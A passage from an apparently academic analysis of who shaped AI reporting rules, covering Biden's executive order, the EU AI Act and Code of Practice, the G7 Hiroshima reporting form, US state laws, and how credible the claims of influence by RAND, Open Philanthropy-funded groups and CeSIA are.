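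Developers had to report their training plans, who owned and held each model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the training process and the weights, and their test results. The order did not specifically require them to report incidents. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, but did not propose a permanent rule until that September. Under the proposal, companies would tell the department each quarter whether they were training a large model or planned to within six months. The department would then send them more detailed questions to answer within 30 days and keep their answers confidential. The public could comment on the whole proposal, but the order had already dictated most of what companies must report, and the detailed questions would come later.

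The proposal also lists four kinds of information as mandated by the order, which has only three. The fourth is other information about models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security, which would have let officials ask about incidents, among much else. Somebody probably added it late, because the word "and" still comes before the third item and the next paragraph refers back to "obligations 1–3". President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final, and a later White House order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

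### What RAND asked for and what it got

In April 2023, six months before the order, Jason Matheny publicly urged senators to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Matheny was the president of RAND, a research organisation that does a great deal of work for the federal government. Under the order, the government used the same Act to ask companies about the same three things.

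A colleague at RAND, Jeff Alstott, made six recommendations to another Senate subcommittee on 19 September, including a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the July white paper was not the only public source for that figure. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote that the order "captures all six". The order did cover all six subjects, but it required much less of developers. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, wanted developers to maintain responsible security, while the order asked them to describe their security. He wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models and said that unsafe ones could be held back, but the order asked for the results of the companies' own tests. He also wanted data centres to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation, and the order sought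 such checks only for foreign customers.

Cruz's letter cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. It also cites a RAND spokesperson's milder account, that RAND provided initial recommendations. The letter is partisan. It accuses the administration of planning censorship and wrongly calls the grant-maker Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. But the matches between RAND's testimony and the order don't depend on the letter. A harder problem is that Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House and may have been repeating ideas that officials already held. In that case, the testimony came before the order but didn't cause it.

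The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes newly released files that reporters obtained under freedom-of-information law. While at the White House, Matheny recruited Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. The files show how Buchanan was hired, but not who wrote any part of the order. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

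### How general-purpose models entered the EU Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, assigned duties according to a system's intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk, for example, while a spam filter was not. The draft had no rules for models like GPT-3, which have no single purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared regulating such models under this scheme to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

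The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocate, objected early. Its submission, Brakel's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), is in the Commission's public consultation record. According to the *Literature note on Future of Life*, a short summary of the submission, the institute wanted the Act to account for AI's full and future risks and used GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence as an example.

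About three months later Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, added an Article 52a that mainly exempted general-purpose systems. Putting such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act, and the duties would fall on whoever adapted it to a regulated purpose. A commenter in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought this would let companies avoid checks on the systems that needed them most. The commenter also noticed that the article made it possible to write rules for general-purpose systems alone, as lawmakers eventually did.

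So general-purpose AI entered the text in a form the institute opposed. Its submission may still have drawn attention to the gap, but companies selling general-purpose systems had at least as much reason to want the first version of the article. No public document shows who suggested the article to the Slovenian officials.

The institute then campaigned to turn the exemption into a duty. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a similar request by ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. According to Open Future's summary, *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), the main argument was that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default and make their creators share responsibility for safety, because these systems spread to new uses faster than the EU can pass laws. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the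 Council agreed to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details for later. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed specific duties for foundation models.

By then, some critics of the safety movement were asking for the same thing. In April 2023 researchers including Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak published a brief with more than 50 signatories, arguing that the EU AI Act should cover a wide range of general-purpose technologies. The AI Now Institute summarises the brief in *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the foundation's president, Mark Surman, warned against "being distracted by hype" and Kak accused industry of trying to stave off regulation. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's position paper, *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), began with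 experts' warnings about the safety of advanced AI.

The final Act gave something to both. Most developers of general-purpose models have to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Late in the negotiations, some governments wanted to rely on voluntary codes instead, which the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called "weak substitutes" for mandatory rules. The binding duties survived, but so many people wanted them by then that the institute's effect is hard to estimate. The institute probably made more difference in 2021 and 2022, when fewer groups were asking for them.

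The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) covers ten subjects. A loose comparison with the final law would overstate the institute's influence, because the Commission's first draft already contained rules on manipulation, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems), an AI board and an EU database. Duties for general-purpose models, whistleblower protection and a right to complain were added later, so those matches are more informative, although consumer and digital rights groups had also asked for ways to complain. The Commission's draft already included incident reporting for high-risk systems, so extending it to the largest models did not require a new idea.

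### From the Act to the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the EU's AI Office with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The final version came out in July 2025 after three published drafts. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety and security must define levels of systemic risk and explain which they consider acceptable. They must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days for the worst disruptions to critical infrastructure.

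Whistleblower protection became less prominent during the drafting. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. In the final Code, non-retaliation is one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. Companies may have asked for this change, or the drafters may have thought the commitment unnecessary because the Act already applies EU whistleblower law. Most of the comments that might explain the change are not public.

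### The G7 writes a questionnaire

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each framework would set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Each company could choose its own thresholds and how to describe them, so the frameworks were hard to compare.

Meanwhile, the G7 group of large economies was developing a standard set of questions, known as the Hiroshima reporting framework, to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, managed the work. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) credits "input from leading AI developers", while the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024) lists businesses, academia, civil society and research institutes. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they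 give quite different impressions of who shaped the questions.

Twenty organisations tested a draft in the summer of 2024, and the G7 kept their responses confidential so that they could speak freely. According to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), fourteen wanted to merge repetitive questions, nine wanted explanations of terms such as "unreasonable risks", and six wanted a closer fit with other voluntary schemes, including the Seoul commitments. The summary lists no requests for more questions. Pilots like this are predictably biased towards shorter forms, because the testers are the people who would have to fill them in.

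The first version opened in February 2025. That April, the OECD published responses from 19 companies, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A second version followed on 28 May 2026. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026), including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the initial list.

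One new question asks how a company defines thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may be considered unreasonable. This closely follows the Seoul wording, and a note to the question cites Seoul. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, claims some of the credit in *The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026). But participants in the 2024 pilot had already asked for a definition of "unreasonable risks" and a closer fit with Seoul, so officials had other reasons to add such a question. Yet the first version came out after those requests and did not include it. The requests alone may not have been enough, though officials may simply have needed more time.

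CeSIA also claims credit for questions on whistleblower protection, but the word "whistleblower" does not appear in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. The nearest equivalent is a question about staff training, which lists "confidential channels to report concerns" as only one example of what a company might describe, so a company could answer by describing an online course instead.

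The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a longer questionnaire, includes questions the G7 could also have asked. It asks AI companies who receives employees' reports, with options ranging from a manager to a public authority, and whether former employees and contractors have fewer channels or weaker protection from retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, but acknowledges that a published policy may still be ineffective.

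### Answers to questions nobody asked

A company can complete every field of either version of the OECD's Hiroshima reporting form without disclosing any incidents. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asks whether a company documents incidents and shares information about them. The second adds a detailed list of who can receive or submit reports. Neither asks how many incidents occurred, so the OECD can compare companies' procedures for handling incidents but not how often they use them. The *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* invited submissions by 1 September 2026 for the OECD's next analytical review. Officials who rely on that review will know most about the subjects the form covers.

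Neither version of the Hiroshima form includes a question about how much compute a company used for training, although several laws treat this as the first thing to know about a model. The EU Act requires developers to document both training compute and energy consumption. The second version of the form mentions energy only as a possible subject of a company's research or investment, but it invites companies to estimate the staff time and expense of compliance. If enough companies answer, people who think reporting is too expensive will have figures to cite, but the form will not have produced a comparable estimate of the harm that reporting prevents.

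Replacing open questions with tick boxes also favours some answers. Companies reporting their safeguards for lawful use of training data can tick a box saying their training is a "non-consumptive use", and another that mentions "transformative" data preparation. These terms come from American arguments that training on copyrighted work is legal. An author whose books a company used without permission would probably not call either a safeguard. Somebody sympathetic to the companies' legal position may well have suggested these boxes, but the OECD has not said publicly who did.

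The second version also replaces questions about "harmful bias", discrimination and disinformation with questions about fairness, "differential outcomes across user groups" and "information integrity", and it drops mentions of the UN's development goals. The United States is a plausible source of these changes, since the Trump administration had told its standards agency in 2025 to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its AI guidance. But the drafters were also shortening and standardising the form, and some of the old subjects remain under blander names.

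### Three states and the return of the audit

State legislators turned several of these voluntary practices into law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers and made developers hire outside auditors. In June 2025, a working group the governor appointed after the veto recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which became law that September, included both but allowed 15 days for most incident reports and did not require outside audits. New York's RAISE Act kept the 72-hour deadline.

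| Text | Incidents | Employees who raise concerns | Thresholds for unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Share information about risks | None | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | No specific duty | None | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No specific duty | None | Companies set their own |
| EU Act (2024) and Code (2025) | Report serious ones | EU whistleblower law applies | Companies that sign the Code define acceptable levels |
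| Hiroshima form, version 1 (2025) | Describe procedures | None | Mentions "unreasonable" risks |
| Hiroshima form, version 2 (2026) | Describe procedures and recipients | An example in a question on training | Asks how companies set them |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Report, usually within 15 days | Legal protection | Developers publish their approach |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Report within 72 hours | No new protection | Developers publish their approach |

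Illinois revived the demand for audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California had therefore only delayed the demand, and a study that ended with SB 53 would have missed its return.

Companies were more willing to accept published frameworks than audits. Many of the largest had promised at Seoul to write such frameworks, so SB 53 mostly obliged them to keep doing so, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. This support makes it harder to divide the credit for reporting than for compute, because an advocate who asked for published frameworks in 2025 wanted something that companies already did, governments already encouraged and other advocates also sought.

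### What the records leave out

The reporting rules went through many more public drafts than the compute thresholds did, so changes to them are easier to date. But the drafts also had more authors, and governments recorded their work unevenly.

| Episode | Official records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul commitments | Final texts | Drafts and negotiations |
| Executive Order 14110 | Final text and a later proposed rule, open to comment | Drafts of the order, answers to the survey |
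| EU AI Act | Consultation responses, successive drafts, lobbying register | Contacts with national governments, much of the final negotiation |
| EU Code of Practice | Successive drafts | Most comments on them |
| Hiroshima framework | Both forms, a summary of the first pilot, companies' answers | Responses to the pilots, who proposed each question |
| State laws | Versions of bills, votes, lists of supporters and opponents | Private talks with governors and legislators |

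American agencies must usually publish a proposal and accept comments before making a rule. Presidents do not have to do this before issuing an executive order, so there is a public file for the Commerce Department's later rule but not for the order.

The EU's transparency register lists organisations that lobby its institutions, along with their budgets and the laws that interest them. The Future of Life Institute gives its registration number in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, so anyone can look up its entry. Commissioners and many senior officials also publish records of their meetings with lobbyists. A typical record gives the date, the participants and a short description of the subject, but not what anyone asked for or whether the official agreed. Lobbying of national ministries falls under each country's own rules, which are often weaker. A company or advocate could have persuaded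 the Slovenian government to add Article 52a without leaving any trace in the EU register.

American lobbying reports list spending, issues, and the agencies or chambers of Congress that lobbyists contacted, but not the individual officials or the positions they were lobbied to take. Lobbying, as the law defines it, does not include testimony to Congress, public comments or written answers to an official's request for specific information. When the White House asks a think tank for technical advice, the reply may never appear in a lobbying report, even if officials copy it into an order. A researcher who relied on these reports would therefore learn much more about what companies did than about what invited experts did.

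## Testimony: what insiders, reporters and experts say

When a think tank privately advises the White House, the people involved sometimes talk about it later. They can describe things that no lobbying register records, such as what somebody asked for in a meeting or why an official cut a sentence. But they forget, and most of them benefit from a particular version of events. On AI policy, the main witnesses are advocates who took part, reporters who spoke to participants, and experts who answered researchers' questions.

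### Fourteen outcomes without names

In July 2026 Charbel-Raphael Segerie, a co-founder of the French group CeSIA, argued that a huge part of the work that mattered in AI governance had been invisible. He estimated that 70 per cent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters written for a single policymaker, and guessed that the invisible share of policy work inside governments might be 90 per cent.

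The essay asks readers if they know who was responsible for 14 outcomes, which fall into roughly five groups.

| Type of outcome | What Segerie listed |
|---|---|
| Persuading or briefing leaders | Convincing the British prime minister Rishi Sunak about AI risks; arranging for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to meet senior officials from several countries; briefing the US administration after Anthropic's Mythos model |
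| Choosing people | The chairs and authors of the international report on AI safety; the scientific panels of the UN and the EU's AI Office; the consortium that runs evaluations for the EU Code of Practice |
| Wording | The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models; a G7 declaration that mentions weapons and cyber risks; the Hiroshima questionnaire |
| Institutions and procedures | The agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute; the AI Office's channel for whistleblowers; letting civil society help draft the Code |
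| Agreements with companies | The Seoul commitments; the large number of companies that signed the Code |

Segerie had guesses about many of these and private information about some, but for many he did not know the answer. He was still sure that none of them came about by luck, and credited "sheer force of will". It is hard to see how he could know this, since luck in Barry's sense means that the outcome was likely without the effort, and someone who doesn't know who made the effort is poorly placed to rule that out. Several items would also have happened in some form whoever lobbied. Somebody had to appoint the chairs of the international report, for example, so the relevant question is whether an outsider suggested the names.

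Readers could easily think CeSIA was behind much of the list, since the essay says the group took part in some of these efforts. Tom, a commenter who works closely with the French AI policy community, thought CeSIA's actions were unlikely to have led to the successes partly credited to it. Segerie replied that the criticism was fair if it was about how the list flattered CeSIA, and he added a note that the group "was not in the vast majority of those rooms". He wrote that the list was meant to show that invisible work exists, not to claim credit for it. The correction makes him a more believable witness because it took some prestige away from his organisation. Tom gave no details either, so outsiders could not tell from the exchange who was right about any particular outcome.

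In the same reply, Segerie named four results that he did attribute to CeSIA and that people could check, or would soon be able to. Two are an opinion poll and an interview with Bengio, which got more than 600,000 views on a popular French YouTube channel. Both are easy to confirm but provide little evidence about policy. The third is a set of changes to the Hiroshima questionnaire, but the published wording on whistleblowers is much weaker than the essay suggests.

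The fourth case involves UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A UNESCO working group was drafting a report on red lines, things that AI developers and users should never do. According to Segerie, the draft explained red lines for how people use AI but had none for how AI systems behave, and it hardly mentioned catastrophic risks or loss of control. CeSIA objected and drafted a section on behaviours, which Segerie says "went in".

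This is a good claim because it identifies the document, the gap and the change. Readers can check whether the finished report contains the section, but only an earlier draft could show that it was once missing, and only the working group could say whether someone else had already asked for it. An international body writing about red lines in 2026 might well have thought of AI behaviour eventually. CeSIA would still have supplied the wording, which can matter a good deal if other governments copy it.

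### Opening the door and walking through it

One of Segerie's colleagues objected that the essay credits insiders with results that depended on outside pressure, since officials may have listened only because newspapers and campaigners had already made AI risk a respectable subject. Segerie partly agreed that English-language press coverage had made many doors easier to open, "but someone still had to walk through them."

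If both are right, the press and the insiders were each necessary, and each could truthfully claim credit for the whole result. Segerie's account of his work suggests how closely the two are connected. In private, he uses a CeSIA poll that found nine French people in favour of AI red lines for every one against to tell political advisers that they can support red lines without political risk. He also withdrew an earlier draft's statement that the general public has no power.

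Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns in public and briefs legislators, made a different criticism. Segerie judges his work partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. According to Segerie, Alfour thinks a high count may show that the advocate has adapted to officials rather than influenced them. Officials tend to cite language they already find acceptable, so an advocate who wants citations will learn to use it.

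Counting adopted recommendations can give a misleading picture of a group's influence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a group sends a ministry 20 recommendations that the ministry already likes. Each has a 60% chance of adoption without the group's help and a 65% chance with it. The group can expect 13 to be adopted, but only one because of its work. If it instead sends 20 unfamiliar recommendations and raises each one's chance from 2% to 12%, it can expect only 2.4 to be adopted, but two because of its work. The group would have twice as much effect with the unfamiliar recommendations, even though less than a fifth as many would be adopted.

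Segerie said he took this argument seriously, and his advice on winning officials' trust partly supports it. He recommends being a "useful assistant" who finds out what an official is working on and helps with it, even when it isn't the advocate's main concern. In a typical memo, the advocate tells the official that a measure is safe to support because another official document already uses the same framing. An idea that spreads this way collects citations quickly. Ten documents may mention it because the first one did, and an advocate who counted them as ten successes would be counting one decision many times.

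Alfour has a stake in the argument too, since ControlAI is committed to the opposite strategy. Its staff have written that they briefed more than 140 British lawmakers. That figure is probably easier to check than Segerie's private memos, but the briefings may not have changed what anyone did.

### What reporters found in Washington

In late 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon published two investigations into AI safety money in Washington. One was about AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies whose salaries ultimately came from Open Philanthropy, and the other was about RAND's part in Biden's executive order. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

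The advisers were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical backgrounds in government offices and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded to critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). After about ten weeks of part-time training, fellows and host offices choose each other, and Horizon pays the fellows for a year or two. Open Philanthropy set up the programme and gave almost $3 million for its first class, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses donations meant to buy particular policy outcomes.

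Horizon disputes that the money affected what fellows did, but not where it came from. A rule against donors giving instructions only partly answers the concern about influence, because a funder who thinks AI is dangerous can pay for more AI specialists in Congress and expect the subject to get more attention, without telling any of them what to think. Some fellows, however, were working on subjects far from catastrophic AI risk. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, these included auditing AI tools for equity, and one fellow helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests.

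A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and two departments. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had supported export controls while working for a House committee, and another had researched them at the agency that administers them.

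The article also reports that Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Congressional offices ignore reporters' questions for many reasons, so the lack of a response does not establish that the fellow was involved. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

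### RAND's larger and smaller accounts of itself

Many readers learned of Politico's RAND story second-hand, through Senator Cruz's letter of September 2024. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz mentions the written drafts and repeats Politico's report that RAND staff were particularly involved in section 4 of the order, which contains the reporting duties. He leaves out who told Politico this. He also claims that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, "openly admitted" before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped to draft it.

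Cruz was probably referring to a remark quoted in the Washington Examiner. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a key executive action that he expected from the White House the following week. Informing an order is less than drafting it, and a remark to one's own staff is not quite an open admission. The remark is still good evidence because Matheny made it before the order came out, so he wasn't claiming credit in hindsight. But the head of a research organisation has good reason to tell colleagues that their work matters.

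Matheny described a larger role for RAND than its spokesperson did later, when referring to initial recommendations. Both accounts could be true, and each suited its audience. Matheny and the spokesperson agree that RAND's work reached the people preparing the order. Cruz, a hostile critic, believes this too, and since his interests are opposed to RAND's, it is probably true. The three don't agree on how much RAND wrote, and nobody has published the drafts that could settle it.

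The financial claims are much easier to check. Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the potential risks of advanced AI. The funder's pages list two gifts that add up to this, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. According to Open Philanthropy, he put the smaller gift, $5.5 million, into a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records the other $10.5 million, part of which went to RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies. Cruz's total is correct, though not all of the money went to work on AI risk.

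Open Philanthropy dates the larger gift to October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott had already made their recommendations to senators by then, so the gift cannot have paid for that work. The earlier gift may have paid for it, and RAND may have known that more money was coming.

| Subject | What people or documents confirm | What remains an inference |
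|---|---|---|
| Fellows' pay | Horizon says Open Philanthropy funded the first class | The money changed what fellows recommended |
| RAND's funding | The funder's pages list both gifts | RAND took its positions because of them |
| RAND and the order | Matheny and a spokesperson say RAND contributed; its testimony came first | RAND wrote particular clauses, or officials would have left them out |
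| Senator Banks's bill | He hosted a fellow before introducing it | The fellow helped to write it |
| Hiring Buchanan | Government records show how Matheny recruited him | His old employer or its funder guided his advice |

The last row comes from the Washington Examiner, which also cautions that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a shared view does not show that money produced it. The article also says that the staff Matheny hired pushed for policies supported by Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Its example is controls on chip exports to China, but it cites a 2025 letter in which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. Because the controls already existed by then, the letter is weak evidence that Anthropic asked for them.

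Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic makes it harder to separate advocates from companies. Cruz described the people whom Open Philanthropy paid as a channel for large AI companies, whereas others saw them as part of a movement that wants to restrain those companies. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A funder can hold shares in an AI company and sincerely fear AI, and will sometimes have both financial and safety reasons to support the same policy.

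### What it means to be linked

In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (October 2023), the Semafor reporter Louise Matsakis described several new AI think tanks and found that most were linked to effective altruism. The links varied a great deal. She reported that one organisation got its money from a group that Open Philanthropy funds. Another, Americans for Responsible Innovation, used its co-founder's money, and its link was that he had helped start an effective altruism group as a Harvard student. The leader of a third had once run a project to create such groups, but had lately tried to distance himself from the movement.

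Newspaper accounts of a "network" tend to count both grants and past membership of a student society as links, which makes the network look larger and better coordinated than the evidence supports. A funder has some leverage over an organisation because it may not renew the grant. Past membership may explain someone's beliefs, but it doesn't give anyone leverage over them.

These groups' public statements about themselves are more useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in a job advertisement that it planned to become one of the major players influencing AI policy. The AI Policy Institute told Matsakis that it had met two dozen lawmakers. These statements are direct evidence of intention and access, but not of what any of the lawmakers did next.

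In December 2023 Bordelon reported that companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also funding congressional staff who worked on AI. If an outside salary is a reason to suspect a Horizon fellow's advice, it is also a reason to suspect advice from company-funded staff, and probably a stronger one, because the companies would be subject to the rules.

### Seventeen interviews about companies

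Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) collected testimony more systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked experts how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI and whether this could lead to regulatory capture, which they define as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. They relied on experts because most information about such influence is not public.

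They found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, relevant institutions, Google searches and referrals from people they knew. They deliberately invited people with varied backgrounds and opinions, but did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Of the 17 interviews, two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

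The interviewer first asked about the goals of regulation and of the industry, then showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms of influence. Interviewees could add to the table and said which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. In academic capture, industry influences researchers, for example by funding a university laboratory, and those researchers then influence officials. Information management means sharing facts selectively or withholding them.

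The study counted the interviews in which experts called a mechanism important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked, so it doesn't show that agenda-setting is the main way companies get what they want. Showing people a table also makes them more likely to mention what is in it. Wei and colleagues define agenda-setting broadly, to include emphasising some data over others and framing problems in ways that favour industry. By that definition, a lobbyist who tells a senator that regulation would help China win an AI race is setting the agenda, even if the lobbyist is only arguing against a proposal that is already on it.

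Some of the examples fit the narrower meaning. One interviewee thought that attention to AI-generated text and images had let police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. Others said that the voluntary safety practices companies announce become the starting point for regulation. Another complained that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know the most and civil society groups find it hard to join in. AI safety advocates could face the same complaint, since a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also a highly technical detail.

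The low counts need to be interpreted as carefully as the high ones. No interviewee said that companies were using private threats to influence policy. This may be because they weren't, or because only the threatened officials would know, and only two interviewees had worked in Congress. Procedural obstruction, such as stalling a committee that writes technical standards, came up once. Low visibility can't explain every low count, however, because campaign donations are public and only four experts considered donations and gifts important.

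Most interviewees were worried about the level of industry influence and where it might lead, but they did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Anyone who cites the figure of 15 out of 17 as proof that companies control the agenda therefore claims more than the interviewees did.

### Reputation as a measure of power

Asking knowledgeable people who has power is one of the oldest methods in this field. For example, in his study of a southern city, Floyd Hunter gathered lists of prominent residents, asked a panel of local judges to pick the most influential, and interviewed the people they chose. The method takes few resources and can reveal influence that never shows up in a vote.

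Dahl's allies attacked the method of asking people who holds power. Wolfinger argued in 1960 that people disagree about what "power" means and may be repeating what they have heard. The questions also tend to presuppose that someone is in charge, so a person asked to name the ten people who run a town will name ten, even if nobody runs it.

Wei and colleagues avoided some of this by asking about mechanisms instead of names. But they too asked how industry influences policy, not who influences it most, and they state that other interests were outside the study's scope. If somebody showed the same table to 17 experts at AI companies and asked how safety advocates exert influence, agenda-setting and relationships would probably rank very high. Neither study could show which side had more power, because each would have covered only one side.

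Experts who learned of an event from the same news report are also not independent witnesses to it. Two interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act. Bloomberg had already published the story, and if both interviewees read it there, the second mention is not additional evidence. The same is true of articles that repeat Politico's reporting on RAND. Politico's records about Buchanan's hiring, however, came from the government and exist independently of its reporting.

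First-hand accounts are stronger evidence, even when they are less dramatic. One think tank executive told the researchers about attending dinners where hosts stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". The account doesn't show how much the dinners changed policy, but it is better evidence that they took place than any number of general claims that companies have influence.

Reputation is a better guide to anticipated reactions, as in Crenson's work on Gary, because the researcher then needs to know what officials believe about a company's power. Academics and think tank staff can only guess at those beliefs.

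### Who gains from which story

Advocates depend on donations, and donors prefer to fund success. If an advocate claims credit 90 per cent of the time after making a decisive contribution and 60 per cent of the time after making none, hearing the claim should raise a 50 per cent belief in the contribution to only 60 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but the incentive to claim credit makes Segerie's refusal to claim most of the outcomes on the list more informative than another organisation's annual report would be.

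Segerie warns donors that they may neglect invisible work because they can't see its results. He may be right, but donors who fund such work must rely on what their grantees tell them privately, which nobody else can contradict. Tom, the commenter, argued that invisible work has no "correction loop" because it attracts no criticism and never visibly fails. He was worried about bad advice, but exaggerated claims would survive for the same reason.

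Insiders also have a reason to keep quiet about their influence. An adviser who boasts about rewriting a minister's speech will not be asked to help with another, so the most influential people may say the least. Public claims are therefore a biased sample of what happened. Silence is not evidence of influence, however, since people who did nothing are also silent.

Officials usually want the decision to be their own, as in Buchanan's reply to the Washington Examiner about whom he answered to. But an official who answers only to the president can still get most of his ideas from a former colleague's paper.

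Describing a network as powerful gives critics a better story and lets politicians attack a policy without discussing its merits. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, particularly when the accusations serve the interests of the companies and investors making them. Advocates may not object strongly to such accusations, because looking powerful helps them recruit staff and raise money. An organisation's admirers and enemies can therefore both be wrong when they agree that it is very influential.

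The interview study also has interests behind it. It came from the RAND centre that Alstott was directing when he testified to the Senate, and its acknowledgements thank Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the July 2023 paper on frontier AI. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for it. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) lists $6 million from Open Philanthropy for the centre that August, too late to have paid for interviews held in the winter. None of this makes the findings false, but the study looked only at companies' influence on AI policy, and it came from an institution that had just advised the White House on AI.

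### Details that someone could check

A few more facts would make most of these accounts much more useful. For the UNESCO report, CeSIA could release the draft it received and the text it sent back, with the dates of both. A member of the working group could then say whether anyone else had asked for a section on behaviours and what the group had planned to do about the gap. RAND could do the same with whatever it sent the White House. Cruz asked for roughly this in his letter, including a detailed account of RAND's role and the names of everyone who had worked on the order before it was published.

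Officials are the best, though imperfect, witnesses to what would have happened without a group's advice. It helps to interview them separately, before they have heard each other's accounts, and to ask what the text said the week before the advice arrived. Officials asked whether the group was influential may say yes out of politeness. They will find it harder to be merely polite if asked which of its suggestions they rejected, and their answers will also show whether they read the advice.

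Advocates should publish their failures too. If a group reports that governments adopted four of its recommendations, readers need to know whether it made five or fifty. Groups could let others check this record by giving dated copies of every memo to a university archive, which could release them after ten years. Officials might be less candid with advisers who did this, so some groups would have good reason to refuse.

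Wei and colleagues promised anonymity so that people would speak freely, but readers therefore cannot find out whether a particular expert was in a position to know. A researcher can partly make up for this by reading the documents privately. If an unnamed official says that a paragraph came from a company's email, and the researcher has read the email and both drafts, the reader no longer has to rely on the official's word alone.

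## Blocked and narrowed proposals: who kept questions off the table

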